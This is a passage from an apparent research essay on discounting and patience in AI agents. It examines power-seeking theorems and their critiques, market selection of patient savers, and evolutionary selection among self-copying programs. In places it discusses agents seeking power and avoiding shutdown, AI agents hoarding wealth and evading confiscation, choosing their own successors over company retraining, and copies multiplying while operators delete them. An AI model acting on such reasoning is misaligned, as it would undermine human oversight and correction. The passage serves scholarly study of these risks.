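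How much patience an agent needs depends on how long it must wait to benefit from the power. With a corridor of d steps without reward, going right is optimal with probability 0.75γ^d. If each step is a year, an agent with a discount rate of 5% a year is more likely than not to go right if the corridor takes no more than about 8 years. At 1% the limit is about 41 years, and at 50% it is one year. Adding rooms on the right can raise these limits, but even with an unlimited number of rooms, the agent with a 5% rate would usually refuse a corridor of more than about 14 years.

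The result also depends on what kinds of goals the agents have. Suppose that each agent values only one of the four rooms and that each room is equally likely to be the one. Three quarters of these agents go right at any discount factor above 0, because they have no use for the left room. Now suppose instead that each agent likes three rooms equally and finds the fourth worthless. Three quarters of these agents like the left room, and they take it even at γ = 0.999, since waiting would bring them nothing better. At γ = 1 they no longer mind the wait and are indifferent between the doors, while the remaining quarter strictly prefers right. In this example the majority for right vanishes as soon as γ drops below 1. (The theorems would also reassign the corridor's reward, which is fixed at zero here.)

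Even for a perfectly patient agent, the more powerful position isn't always the better choice. In an example from Turner and colleagues with γ = 1, going north has a power of 3/4 and going north-east a power of 2/3, yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. Going north keeps an extra final state within reach but is a detour for most agents.

### How the discount factor changes what counts as power

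Power itself depends on the discount factor. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), examines the two extremes. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward. If actions have predictable results and rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the most power-seeking action is then the move to the state with the most immediate successors, even if those successors offer no further options. Near γ = 1 the ranking of actions can reverse, because the agent's long-run options matter most.

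The thesis's formulas make it easy to construct an example in which the discount factor γ determines which of two states has more power. One move leads to a state with three immediate successors, all of which lead to the same terminal state. Another leads to a state with a single successor, which then offers a choice of three terminal states. With uniform rewards, the first state has a power of 0.75(1 − γ) + 0.5γ and the second 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.75γ. The first has more power at γ = 0 (0.75 versus 0.5), the two are equal at γ = 0.5, and the second has more at γ = 0.9 (0.725 versus 0.525). An observer who doesn't know an agent's discount factor therefore can't always tell which of its moves would be power-seeking.

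The ambiguity disappears for very patient agents. Turner proves that every environment of this kind has a discount factor above which the ranking of states by power no longer changes. The ranking is therefore the same for any two agents above that threshold, even if one is much more patient than the other.

The thesis also shows that at γ = 1 no action can be expected to increase the agent's power, and that staying put, when possible, is always among the most power-seeking actions. An agent with this discount factor loses nothing by waiting, so its power already reflects everything it could reach later. In the two-door example, the starting point has a power of 4/5 at γ = 1 because all four rooms are still available. Going right reduces this to 3/4, and going left reduces it to 1/2. A perfectly patient agent therefore gains no power by collecting resources that will still be available later.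 It has to hurry only if they might disappear or someone else might take them.

### What the theorems leave unshown

All these results concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, and Turner and colleagues caution that the results don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. A later chapter of Turner's thesis extends the power-seeking tendency to many suboptimal decision procedures. Critics have mostly attacked a different step, the inference from "most reward functions" to the agents that people will build.

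In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. Designers choose rewards for a reason, so we can't learn what goals their systems will have by counting all possible rewards. He also points out that the argument for catastrophe requires much more than agents keeping their options open. It requires them to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent might value its options and still think that keeping them comes nowhere near justifying that.

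*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also uses a thought experiment to question the counting of states. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent will see that moving among its states is much like being shut down. In the second case, knowing that shutdown is only one state among many gives us little reason to predict that agents will avoid it.

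The two-door example has the same weakness. Redescribing the left room as ten rooms with independent rewards lowers the probability that right is optimal at γ = 1 from 75% to 3/13, or about 23%. The theorems are therefore only as informative as the division of the world into states, and applying them requires a reason to think that the agent's values really do vary from one state to the next. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This claim about engineering is plausible, but the theorems don't support it.

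None of Thorstad's five challenges in the 2024 paper or the three in the later one is about time horizons, but his point about designers also applies to patience. The theorems cover many possible reward functions but keep the discount factor fixed. If we also treated the discount factor as unknown in the two-door example and drew it uniformly between 0 and 1, right would be optimal with a probability of only 37.5%. There is little reason to choose a uniform distribution, since the length of a step is arbitrary, but assuming that γ is close to 1 also needs a justification.

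Tarsney defends part of the thesis without a discount factor. His agents move through a decision tree and care only about the final outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one branch offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to take it than the other. If the branch extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly take it, and will accept some loss or risk to get there.

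Most real choices involve trade-offs, so the better option depends on the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two branches. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first branch, which guarantees success, over the second, which succeeds with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3, so neither branch is simply more powerful. Near-absolute power would suit both agents, so Tarsney makes an exception for it, unless the agent is already content or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. In a world of many rivals, where no agent can realistically gain that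 much power, he expects the thesis to predict relatively little.

He mentions the discounted sum of rewards as a limitation of the earlier theorems, but doesn't discuss how long an agent might have to wait for power to become useful. His assumptions about randomly generated goals imply that the population of agents has no bias towards the present, although individual agents can be impatient. The assumptions require any assignment of values to outcomes to remain exactly as likely when two outcomes swap values. If "a hospital in 2030" and "a hospital in 2060" are different outcomes, a random agent is then as likely to prefer the later one as the earlier. With a bias towards the present, the agents in the two-door example would start to choose the left room again.

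The theorems therefore can't serve as evidence that advanced agents will be patient. They take an agent's discount factor as given and, where gaining power requires a sacrifice, derive power-seeking from patience. They do allow a limited inference from power-seeking to patience. If the agent in the two-door example is equally likely to have a discount factor of 0.5 or 1, seeing it enter the worthless corridor raises the probability that it is patient from 1/2 to 2/3. But if both doors led to corridors, the same choice would not be evidence about its patience.

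## Patient savers in a market: how they come to own most of the wealth

Frank Ramsey conjectured in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) that a society whose members discount the future at different rates would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none.

In the usual version of his model, households earn wages and can own capital but can't borrow. Suppose that patient households discount the future at 1% a year and impatient ones at 5%, and that the economy doesn't grow in the long run. A household adds to its capital when the return is above its discount rate, and runs its capital down when the return is below it. At a return of 3%, the patient households save and the impatient ones spend their capital. The patient households keep saving as long as the return is above 1%, and their saving pushes the return down towards that level.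 By the time the return gets there, the impatient households have only their wages.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that the most patient household holds all the capital in the model's steady state. An economy that reaches a steady state stays there, but it might never reach one. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that in a version where time runs continuously, as in Ramsey's original, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time.

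### How fast a patient minority takes over

The impatient households in Ramsey's society keep their wages because nobody will lend to them. In a complete market, agents can trade claims on consumption at any future date and in any future event, so impatient households can borrow against their future wages and lose those too.

Suppose that two agents agree about what the future holds, and that each gets utility log c from consuming c in a given year. Agent i has an annual discount factor of βᵢ and wants the largest possible sum of βᵢᵗ log cᵢ(t). Let p(t) be today's price for a unit of consumption delivered in year t. The agent has planned well if the last dollar it spends on each year adds the same utility. An extra unit in year t adds βᵢᵗ/cᵢ(t) and costs p(t), so

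βᵢᵗ / cᵢ(t) = λᵢ p(t),

where λᵢ is a constant that is smaller for richer agents. Both agents face the same prices, so dividing one agent's condition by the other's removes p(t) and leaves

c₁(t)/c₂(t) = (β₁/β₂)ᵗ · c₁(0)/c₂(0).

If the patient agent has an annual discount factor of 0.99 and the impatient agent has one of 0.95, the ratio of the patient agent's consumption to the impatient agent's grows by 4.2% a year and doubles about every 17 years. A patient agent that starts with 1% of all consumption reaches half after about 111 years, when the ratio has risen from 1/99 to 1.

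Its share of the wealth rises sooner. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey of research on which traders survive in markets, note that an agent with logarithmic utility consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period and invests the rest. Here that is 1% for the patient agent and 5% for the impatient one. The patient agent therefore owns five times as much per unit of consumption, and it has half the wealth after about 72 years. (Wealth here includes the present value of future income.)

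| Year | Patient agent's share of consumption | Patient agent's share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 7.4% | 28% |
| 100 | 38% | 76% |
| 150 | 83% | 96% |
| 200 | 97.5% | 99.5% |

Both agents earn the same interest rate throughout. If total consumption is constant, the rate starts at about 5.2%, because most borrowers and lenders are impatient. The patient agent would accept less, so it lends. As its share of wealth grows, the rate falls to 3.1% when the two agents consume equally, and eventually to about 1%.

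The speed depends on the gap between the discount factors. The same patient agent would need about 450 years to get from 1% of consumption to half against a rival with a factor of 0.98, but only 12 years against AIs that discount at 50% a year, which some people have proposed building for safety. So in an economy that starts out with almost entirely impatient AIs, a few patient agents could own most of the wealth within a couple of decades.

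The most patient agents can outlast the others in a market even if traders don't know the equilibrium prices from the start. *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models* follows a market moving towards equilibrium and finds that, with logarithmic utility, only the most patient agents remain in the end.

### Patience against accuracy

Agents usually disagree about the future, and those with better forecasts place better bets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) ask whether markets favour these agents. They show that in a complete market where total consumption stays within fixed bounds, whether an agent survives depends only on its discount factor and beliefs, not on its attitude to risk. An agent survives if its consumption does not fall towards zero.

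The survey gives a formula for the case where the same random event, such as a coin toss, repeats every period with fixed probabilities. Write p(s) for the true probability of outcome s and qᵢ(s) for the probability that agent i gives it. The agent's survival index is

sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σ p(s) log[p(s)/qᵢ(s)].

The sum measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the truth and is zero only if those beliefs are exactly right. An agent whose index is lower than another agent's vanishes with probability 1.

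A yearly bet on a fair coin shows where the formula comes from. A patient agent with a discount factor of 0.99 wrongly thinks that heads has a probability of 60%, while its rival has a factor of 0.95 and knows that the probability is 50%. Each toss multiplies the ratio of the patient agent's wealth to its rival's by 0.99/0.95, for the difference in patience, and by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome. Heads therefore raises the patient agent's relative wealth by 25%, and tails lowers it by 17%. One head and one tail together raise it by about 4%, so it doubles roughly every 33 years, and the better forecaster's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero.

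In this sense, selection can favour patient agents over smarter ones. Prices don't correct the mistake, because in the long run they reflect the beliefs of whoever owns the wealth. But patience can offset only a limited amount of error. The patient agent breaks even if it believes that heads has a probability of about 64%, and it loses if it believes 70%.

The break-even point also depends on how often the agents bet. More frequent tosses increase the yearly losses from a wrong belief but not the yearly gain from patience. With monthly tosses, the patient agent's estimate of the probability of heads can be no higher than about 54% if it is to break even, and with daily tosses the limit is 50.8%. Software that trades thousands of times a day would therefore gain much more from slightly better forecasts than from a lower discount rate.

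This advantage lasts only as long as the errors do, because an agent that learns the true odds stops losing wealth through its mistakes. Blume and Easley report that even among agents that learn the truth, those with more parameters to estimate learn more slowly and vanish if discount factors are equal. But this handicap grows only with the logarithm of time, whereas the effect of different discount factors grows in proportion to time. So if AI agents all become good forecasters, the most patient should eventually own most of the wealth.

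Selection doesn't require agents to have discount factors. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) describes a result from their 1992 paper about traders who follow fixed rules for saving and investing. A trader wins if it saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as anyone else and divides its investments among outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. A patient, well-informed agent with logarithmic utility would behave this way.

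The winner only has to be more patient than its competitors. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who compared market selection to a race in which the prize goes to the relatively fastest "even if all the competitors loaf." If the most patient agent in a market discounts at 5% a year, selection will leave the wealth with that agent. The wealth will go to an agent that weighs the far future almost as heavily as the present only if somebody builds or becomes such an agent.

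### When an agent with no time preference loses

In a growing economy, how much an agent saves depends partly on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to it as it consumes more. A person who expects to be much richer in 20 years may see little point in saving for that time, even if they care about it as much as about today. Economists often describe this rate of decline with a number, γ. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. With γ near 0, the millionth unit of consumption is worth almost as much as the first.

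For this family of utility functions and equally accurate beliefs, Blume and Easley's extended survival index favours the agent with the lowest value of

ρ + γg,

where ρ is its rate of pure time preference and g the growth rate of the economy. Suppose that growth is 3%. An agent with no pure time preference and a γ of 2 has a value of 6%. An agent with a pure time preference of 5% and a γ near 0 has a value of about 5%, so it saves more and takes over. Paperclip maximisers resemble the second agent, since they don't mind making all their paperclips in the same decade. People who want to live well every year resemble the first, and faster growth puts them at a greater disadvantage.

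*Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that the curvature of preferences can matter even without overall growth if there are very many traders, because each trader is so small that its consumption can grow without limit even though the total can't. A market with millions of small AI agents might come close to this case.

When markets are incomplete, selection can also favour traders with less accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two equally patient traders can buy only one asset, which doubles their money every period. One trader knows this, and the other always expects the asset to triple their money. Both have utility functions that make them save more when they expect a higher return, so each period the accurate trader saves a quarter of its wealth and the optimist saves three eighths. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader owns only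 2.5% of their combined wealth after nine periods. The optimist comes to own the rest because its mistaken forecast makes it save as a more patient trader would.

In a similar example with a complete market, the accurate trader could bet against the optimist and would survive. Blume and Easley also mention a model with only money and one risky asset in which the market drives out a trader that has correct beliefs and is not very impatient.

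A firm can also fail by paying out too much in dividends. Blume and Easley describe work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms that maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain reserve, because its owners would rather have any money beyond that. A long enough run of losses will exhaust any fixed reserve, so the firm will almost certainly go bankrupt eventually. Firms that pay out less have a chance of surviving for ever. An AI company that serves its shareholders perfectly may therefore not survive.

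### From wealth to influence over the far future

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano used this kind of reasoning to forecast the future of civilisation. He argued that natural selection ultimately favours patience, because patient investors accumulate wealth and people who care more about the future may have more children in order to influence it. He also expected people who care what government looks like in a century to use their political influence to shape it, instead of trying to win today's disputes. He concluded that the people with the most influence over the world in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then.

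The market models support the first example best, although Christiano attributes the investors' success to higher returns, whereas the patient in the models spend less. The second example depends on how values pass from parents to children. The third is the weakest, because political influence is difficult to save. A vote left unused this year doesn't yield extra votes next year, so a patient faction has to turn its influence into something durable, such as a constitution or an endowment.

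Christiano thought this had not happened in the past because animals, including people, rarely choose what to do by reasoning back from distant outcomes, and because parents can't pass on their values reliably. Machines might overcome both obstacles. He also expected people's long-term preferences to be mostly altruistic, so he was optimistic about a future in which those preferences dominate.

Crawford (2024) disputes this optimism in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering. Crawford models groups whose shares of the population rise or fall depending on how fast their values spread. Well-meaning people who care about the long term take over if they spread their values faster than everyone else, but fanatics also care about the long term.

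In one of Crawford's examples, a well-meaning group starts at 1% of the population with a propagation rate of 1.5, a fanatical group starts at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and the short-sighted majority has a rate of 1. The well-meaning group peaks at just over 20% of the population, while the fanatical group keeps growing. Crawford admits that no group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently, but thinks we have no good basis for predicting which would lead in the long run.

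This is a strong objection to the claim that the future will be good, but not to the claim that patient agents will control it, since the fanatics who win are patient too.

Crawford has another argument that does bear on patience. People who care about the long term and think carefully about it hesitate to take drastic action because they know how uncertain its effects are and may doubt their own values. Someone who cares only about the next few years may quickly reshape an institution for personal gain, with consequences that last for generations. In the market models, a saver who hesitates loses nothing because unspent money earns interest. But when a decision can be made only once, someone less cautious may make it first.

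The economist Robin Hanson makes a prediction similar to Christiano's, that our descendants will take much longer views than we do. His argument in *Long Views Are Competitive* is based on constraints. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can expect to survive the next year but probably not several decades, so an agent with a long horizon has to deal with disadvantages that one with a short horizon can largely ignore. He also thinks that most people who claim to care about the long term today spend too much time debating what they want and too little time on how to compete.

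### Why do today's institutions save so little?

In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson himself raises the puzzle of why patient savers do not already own most of the wealth. Nations, religions, firms and families have competed for centuries, and many of them outlive any person. Financial returns have long been well above the economy's growth rate, so an institution with a long view could have bought influence over the future cheaply by saving.

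If returns stayed at 5% a year and the economy grew at 2%, an institution that started with a millionth of the world's wealth and spent nothing would own as much as everyone else combined in under 500 years. Several universities and churches are older than that, but none has come close to owning that much.

Hanson takes the gap between returns and growth as strong evidence that people discount the future directly. In a Ramsey model with logarithmic utility, the long-run return is the pure rate of time preference plus the growth rate, so these figures would imply a pure time preference of 3% a year. But with a γ of 2 the implied rate is only 1%, and part of a typical financial return compensates investors for risk. The gap alone therefore isn't enough to determine how much people care about the future, though it does show that patient savers could have gained a great deal and for some reason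 haven't.

Hanson considers three explanations. Genes may still control how much weight people give to the future. People may be so bad at long-term planning that institutions have learned not to trust them with large reserves, which they could waste or steal. Or cultures may not have discovered reliable ways to hold assets and carry out plans over centuries, although they have done so in particular areas such as winning converts. He leans towards the last explanation.

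He cites projects that cost over a billion dollars each as evidence of poor planning. Together they take up 8% of world production, and they usually run late, go over budget, and have costs that exceed their benefits. He also mentions families that make a fortune and lose it within three generations. If either of his last two explanations is correct, the market models are right about what patience would achieve, but people have lacked the means to practise it for long enough.

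### Would AI agents do better?

A patient saver needs secure property. If an AI agent can't hold assets, its earnings go to its operator, and the operator's patience determines how much is reinvested. An agent with no pure time preference accumulates nothing if the company that owns it pays out every dollar. But software doesn't age, so an agent that did control its assets could follow the same savings plan for all 111 years of the example, while a person would need equally patient heirs.

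The saver also needs enforceable claims. In the example above, the patient agent earns about 5% of all income but consumes 97.5% of it after 200 years, and its debtors pay nearly all of the difference. The more successful the agent is, the more its debtors would gain by refusing to pay. AI agents might be better than people at making binding agreements with each other, especially if they can inspect one another's code. That won't help much if most debtors are people and people run the courts.

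Confiscation can easily undo the effects of patience. An annual levy of 4% on the patient agent's wealth alone would cancel the advantage of a discount factor of 0.99 over one of 0.95. Even a 1% annual chance of losing everything would leave the agent only about a one-in-three chance of keeping its fortune for 111 years. AI agents might spread their assets over many countries and be hard to trace. But they may be easier targets than rich people, since a government that taxed or seized a machine's savings might not lose any votes.

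AI agents have the clearest advantage in controlling their successors. Christiano describes a founder who wants a charity to keep its purpose for generations. The charity has to hire from the general population, so its values slowly drift back towards the average. An AI agent could staff its organisation with exact copies of itself. If all the copies save at the same rate, the fortune need not disappear within a few generations.

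Agents have this advantage if they choose their own successors. At present, companies decide when to retrain or replace their models, and a new model may not share the old one's goals. If a company replaces its model every year, a plan to save for a century will last only if a hundred models in turn, or the company itself, continue it. That would be more like the charity with changing staff than an immortal investor. A lasting institution could still behave patiently if it gave each new model the same instructions about saving, whatever the models cared about.

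### Does selection still favour some goals over others?

Suppose these conditions hold and only very patient agents are left. One wants to make paperclips and another wants to build hospitals, but both plan to accumulate as much as they can for the next thousand years and spend it afterwards. They save the same fraction of their wealth. If they also forecast equally well, the ratio of their fortunes stays constant, so selection no longer favors either goal. Christiano likewise concludes that competition should not favor some values over others among machines that expand only because expansion is useful. How much of the future goes to hospitals then depends on how much each agent owned at the beginning.

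The conclusion applies only to goals that can wait. An agent that wants to help people while they are ill has to spend money every year. If it gives away 3% of its wealth each year while the others spend nothing, its relative wealth halves about every 23 years, even though it has no pure time preference and cares just as much about people who will be ill in the next millennium. Selection would thus remove many of the goals that people think most important well before the process was complete.

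Selection would also resume once the agents started spending. After a thousand years, the agents that want to build hospitals or make paperclips begin to use up their fortunes. An agent that values wealth for its own sake has no reason to stop saving, so its share of total wealth starts to grow again.

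## Reproduction and copying: which discount rate natural selection favours

Selection among savers favours patience, because money left untouched earns interest, but selection on reproduction doesn't simply do the same. An organism that waits a year before reproducing gains only if the wait makes it more fertile, and meanwhile its rivals' offspring are having offspring of their own. Biologists and economists have worked out which discount rate selection on reproduction favours, mostly to explain why people are impatient.

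### Why later offspring count for less

Suppose a population of 1,000 doubles every year. An offspring born today is a thousandth of the population, and one born next year is only a two-thousandth. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) gives the intuition that today's offspring can itself have two offspring by next year, so two births next year are worth one today.

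The Euler–Lotka equation generalises this to organisms that can reproduce at several ages:

Σ λ^(−a) · l(a) · m(a) = 1

Here a is an age in years, and the sum runs over all ages. The probability that a newborn survives to age a is l(a), and m(a) is the average number of offspring a survivor has at that age. The growth factor λ is the number by which the population multiplies each year once its mix of ages is stable, so a λ of 1.02 means growth of 2% a year. If we discount a newborn's expected offspring by how much the population grows before they are born, they add up to one. As Collins recounts in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, the biologist Ronald Fisher noticed that the growth rate acts as an interest rate here.

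Delaying reproduction can slow a type's growth even if it has the same number of offspring. Suppose everyone survives to age 2 and dies after reproducing at that age. One type has one offspring at age 1 and two at age 2, so its yearly growth factor λ satisfies 1/λ + 2/λ² = 1, which gives λ = 2. A second type has all three offspring at age 2, so 3/λ² = 1 and λ is only about 1.73. After ten years, its numbers relative to the first type have fallen by about three quarters. It would need a fourth offspring at age 2 to grow as fast as the first.

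Postponing a birth by a year must therefore yield two births in this population. If only half the parents survived the year and the population still doubled, each survivor would need four. In general the required number is λ/S, where S is the chance of surviving the year. Taking logarithms turns this into a discount rate:

discount rate = ln λ − ln S = r + δ,

where r is the population's growth rate and δ is the death rate, which is a hazard rate. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, show that selection favours this rate when each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's. It is zero only if the population doesn't grow and its members don't die.

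Whether greater danger favours impatience depends on what happens to fertility, though the formula seems to imply that it always does. Robson and Samuelson point out that if fertility stays the same, extra deaths that strike all ages equally reduce growth by as much as they raise mortality, so the discount rate does not change. For example, if the first type has only a 50% chance of surviving each year, its λ falls from 2 to 1 and the population stops growing. A parent that postpones a birth must still have two offspring later to make up for it, because it has only a 50% chance of living that long. A population that has stopped growing can therefore still consist of very impatient individuals.

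### Estimates for people

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, model generations that each decide how much to leave to the next. They find that selection favours agents who follow the "golden rule" of saving, which gives the highest sustainable consumption per person. These agents act as if they cared equally about the average person in every generation. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that these agents' discount rate nevertheless reflects long-run population growth.

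The two findings are compatible because a larger generation divides what it inherits among more people. If the population doubles in each generation, a sack of grain adds half as much to average consumption in the next generation as in this one. An agent that cares equally about the average person in both generations will save the sack only if doing so yields at least two sacks for the next. Hansson and Stuart used population growth in several European countries since 1500 to estimate a discount rate of between zero and a few per cent a year.

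For most of human history the population hardly grew, so the basic formula reduces to the mortality rate. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of hunter-gatherer mortality that range from 1% a year at age ten to 4% at age sixty. Some studies of people today find discount rates as high as 12 to 20%, so either something besides mortality explains the difference or the studies measure the wrong thing.

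The anthropologist Alan Rogers proposed that sex is part of the explanation. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considers a mother who gives up some consumption so that her daughter will benefit on reaching the mother's present age. A rare gene that inclines the mother to do this has only a one-half chance of being in the daughter. The gene therefore spreads only if the daughter's benefit is more than twice the mother's sacrifice, and population growth raises the requirement further. The break-even interest rate i over a generation of T years satisfies

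e^(iT) = 2e^(rT), so i = (ln 2)/T + r.

The ln 2 comes from the relatedness of one half between mother and daughter. With no population growth and a generation of 28.9 years (the figure for Taiwan in 1906), the discount rate is 2.4% a year. Rogers thought this agreed reasonably well with long-term real interest rates.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a published comment on the paper, support the general approach but reject this result. Mothers have children at different ages. To break even, a 20-year-old who saves for her newborn until the child is 20 needs the money to double in 20 years, which takes about 3.5% a year. A 30-year-old who saves until her newborn is 30 needs it to double in 30 years, which takes about 2.3%. No single interest rate lets both mothers break even, so most such transfers will be either zero or as large as possible, and they can't determine the rate.

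Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers ignores the chance that the daughter dies before she receives anything, and that he treats all offspring as equally valuable to a gene even though some inherit more than others. In their example, parents do save for their children, and the relatedness of one half still matters, but the discount rate depends on how consumption affects survival at each age, so the figure of 2% doesn't follow.

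In the later model by Robson and colleagues, sexual reproduction may even make people more patient. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so selection favours parents who spend more on their own survival and less on their children's. These parents are more likely to be alive next year, so they have more reason to care about it.

### Disasters that strike everyone at once

Robson and Samuelson explain humans' high discount rates by distinguishing risks that individuals face separately from risks they share. Suppose that in any year a family is equally likely to double or to halve. If families have good and bad years independently, a large population grows by 25% a year, the average of the two outcomes. If all families have the same good and bad years, one good year and one bad year leave the population where it started, so it doesn't grow in the long run.

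Disasters that strike the whole population slow its growth, but if they strike all ages equally, they don't help those who reproduce late. They shrink every lineage by the same proportion, so the lineages' relative sizes don't change. Between disasters the population grows quickly, and lineages that reproduce late fall further behind. The discount rate that selection favours is therefore higher than the sum of the long-run growth rate and the average death rate.

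Robson and Robalino (2025) give a numerical example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. If women had 0.15 daughters a year between the ages of 15 and 45 and nobody died before 45, the population would grow by about 5.5% a year. Suppose accidents and disease kill 2% of people in an ordinary year, and each year also has a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills 97% of the population. Long-run growth is then about zero, and a person's average risk of death is about 3% a year. The basic formula gives a discount rate of 3%, but selection favours 5.5%.

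To show that a catastrophe on this scale is plausible, Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that somewhat less than a million years ago the number of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000. The number then stayed near 1,000 for around 100,000 years, which doesn't fit a model in which each year's shock is independent of the last. A discount rate of 5.5% is still far below the rates many experiments find. Robson and Robalino suspect that the experiments partly measure people's difficulty with the questions.

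If the shocks affect some ages more than others, selection can also favour a discount rate that falls as an individual gets older. Such individuals still keep to their plans, because the rate depends on their age and not on how far away a reward is. They meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency without discounting exponentially.

### Software that copies itself

None of these models is about software, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. But software fits one common assumption better than people do. Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, note that most models of this kind assume asexual reproduction, in which all descendants except mutants are clones.

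Rogers notes that the ln 2 term disappears if offspring are genetically identical to their parents, because relatedness is then 1 and ln 1 is zero. Hanson (1997) drew a similar conclusion in *Evolved Preferences*. He expected the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to win out and our descendants to be "very patient".

This conclusion depends on Rogers being right about the effect of the term that copying removes. If sex instead makes parents more patient, as Robson and colleagues think it may, exact copying could make agents less patient. The copies' goals may also change. If retraining alters the goals of one copy in ten at each round of copying, only 28% of descendants will still have the original goals after twelve rounds. An agent that invests in its descendants' success would then have to discount the benefit because some of them won't share its goals, much as the mother in Rogers's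 model discounts benefits to her descendants.

The growth rate probably matters much more. If a population of programs doubles every 30 days, a lineage that puts off copying for 360 days misses twelve doublings, so it needs a 4,096-fold advantage at the end of the wait to break even. It could get this by starting 4,096 copies at once where it would otherwise have started one. At slower growth rates, the same delay requires a much smaller advantage.

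| Population doubles every | Advantage needed after waiting 30 days | Advantage needed after waiting 360 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8-fold | 69 billion-fold |
| 30 days | 2-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 90 days | 1.26-fold | 16-fold |
| 360 days | 1.06-fold | 2-fold |
| 3,600 days | 1.006-fold | 1.07-fold |

A lineage might instead use the time to become permanently better at copying. Suppose it spends 360 days rewriting its code and can then double every 20 days, while its rivals double every 30 days from the start. It begins copying twelve doublings behind and makes up one every 60 days, so it catches up after another 720 days. By then, each program that started copying on the first day would have about 69 billion descendants, and the available computers would probably have run out long before. If the same improvement took only 30 days, the lineage would catch up 60 days later, when its rivals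 had multiplied only eightfold. Even when growth is very fast, a lineage can therefore benefit from delaying copying to make improvements that bring gains quickly.

Growth this fast can't last, because every copy needs hardware to run on. Selection should favour haste while growth is fast and patience once it slows, but the shift to patience depends on why growth slows. If new copies can't find free computers while existing ones keep running undisturbed, a program loses little by waiting. If instead operators delete half of all running copies every 30 days and the surviving copies replace them, the population stays constant, but a program that waits 30 days has only a 50% chance of still running. Selection then favours as much haste as it did when the population was doubling.

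Selection could also favour impatience if operators occasionally shut down almost every copy and the survivors then multiplied quickly. Long-run growth might be close to zero, but impatience would still be an advantage during the periods of rapid growth. This requires the shutdowns to affect impatient and patient lineages equally. If operators removed the fastest copiers first, selection would favour the slower ones.

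Patient lineages might also be very rare by the time conditions suit them. If one waited 360 days without gaining anything, a lineage that started at the same size and doubled every 30 days would outnumber it 4,096 to 1. If growth then stopped and patience gave the first lineage a relative gain of 5% a year, it would need about 170 years to match the other's size.

These arguments apply to programs that influence when they are copied. At present, companies mostly decide how many copies of a model to run, so a model spreads if it is worth running. A company might copy a model because it is good at year-long projects, in which case patience would help it spread even if the number of copies doubled every month.

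### Selection acts only on behaviour

Suppose that two programs compete in a population that doubles every 30 days. One has no pure time preference and wants as many descendants as possible in a thousand years. It starts copying itself immediately because it calculates that copies made now will have the most time to multiply. The other values a new copy half as much for every 30 days it has to wait. It also starts copying immediately, without calculating anything about the population. The two lineages grow equally fast, so selection can't favour either.

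If growth slows, the first program recalculates and begins to make investments that take years to pay off, while the second keeps favouring quick returns and falls behind. Robson and Robalino show that selection favours a time preference that adapts to the environment, at least if agents can observe the change and changes are rare. But an agent could adapt without caring equally about all dates. A third program, with a built-in discount rate that fell as free computers ran out, could behave exactly like the first.

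Robson and Samuelson allow for this when they write that evolution would give an agent certain preferences or, more precisely, "behavior consistent with such preferences". They think people care directly about goods such as food and status, and don't work out how each decision will affect their reproduction. If so, human impatience may be a pure time preference that our ancestors acquired because it suited their rates of growth and death. AI agents that went through the same kind of competition might acquire one too, or they might instead be good at forecasting growth.

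## Races and seizure: when competition rewards haste

A patient agent gains by leaving resources alone only if they are still there when it returns. Savers in a market can rely on this as long as their property is secure. But some resources belong to nobody until somebody takes them, and a rival can use threats to take what an agent already owns. In these cases, competition can reward haste, even among agents that all care about the distant future.

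### A stock that everyone can draw on

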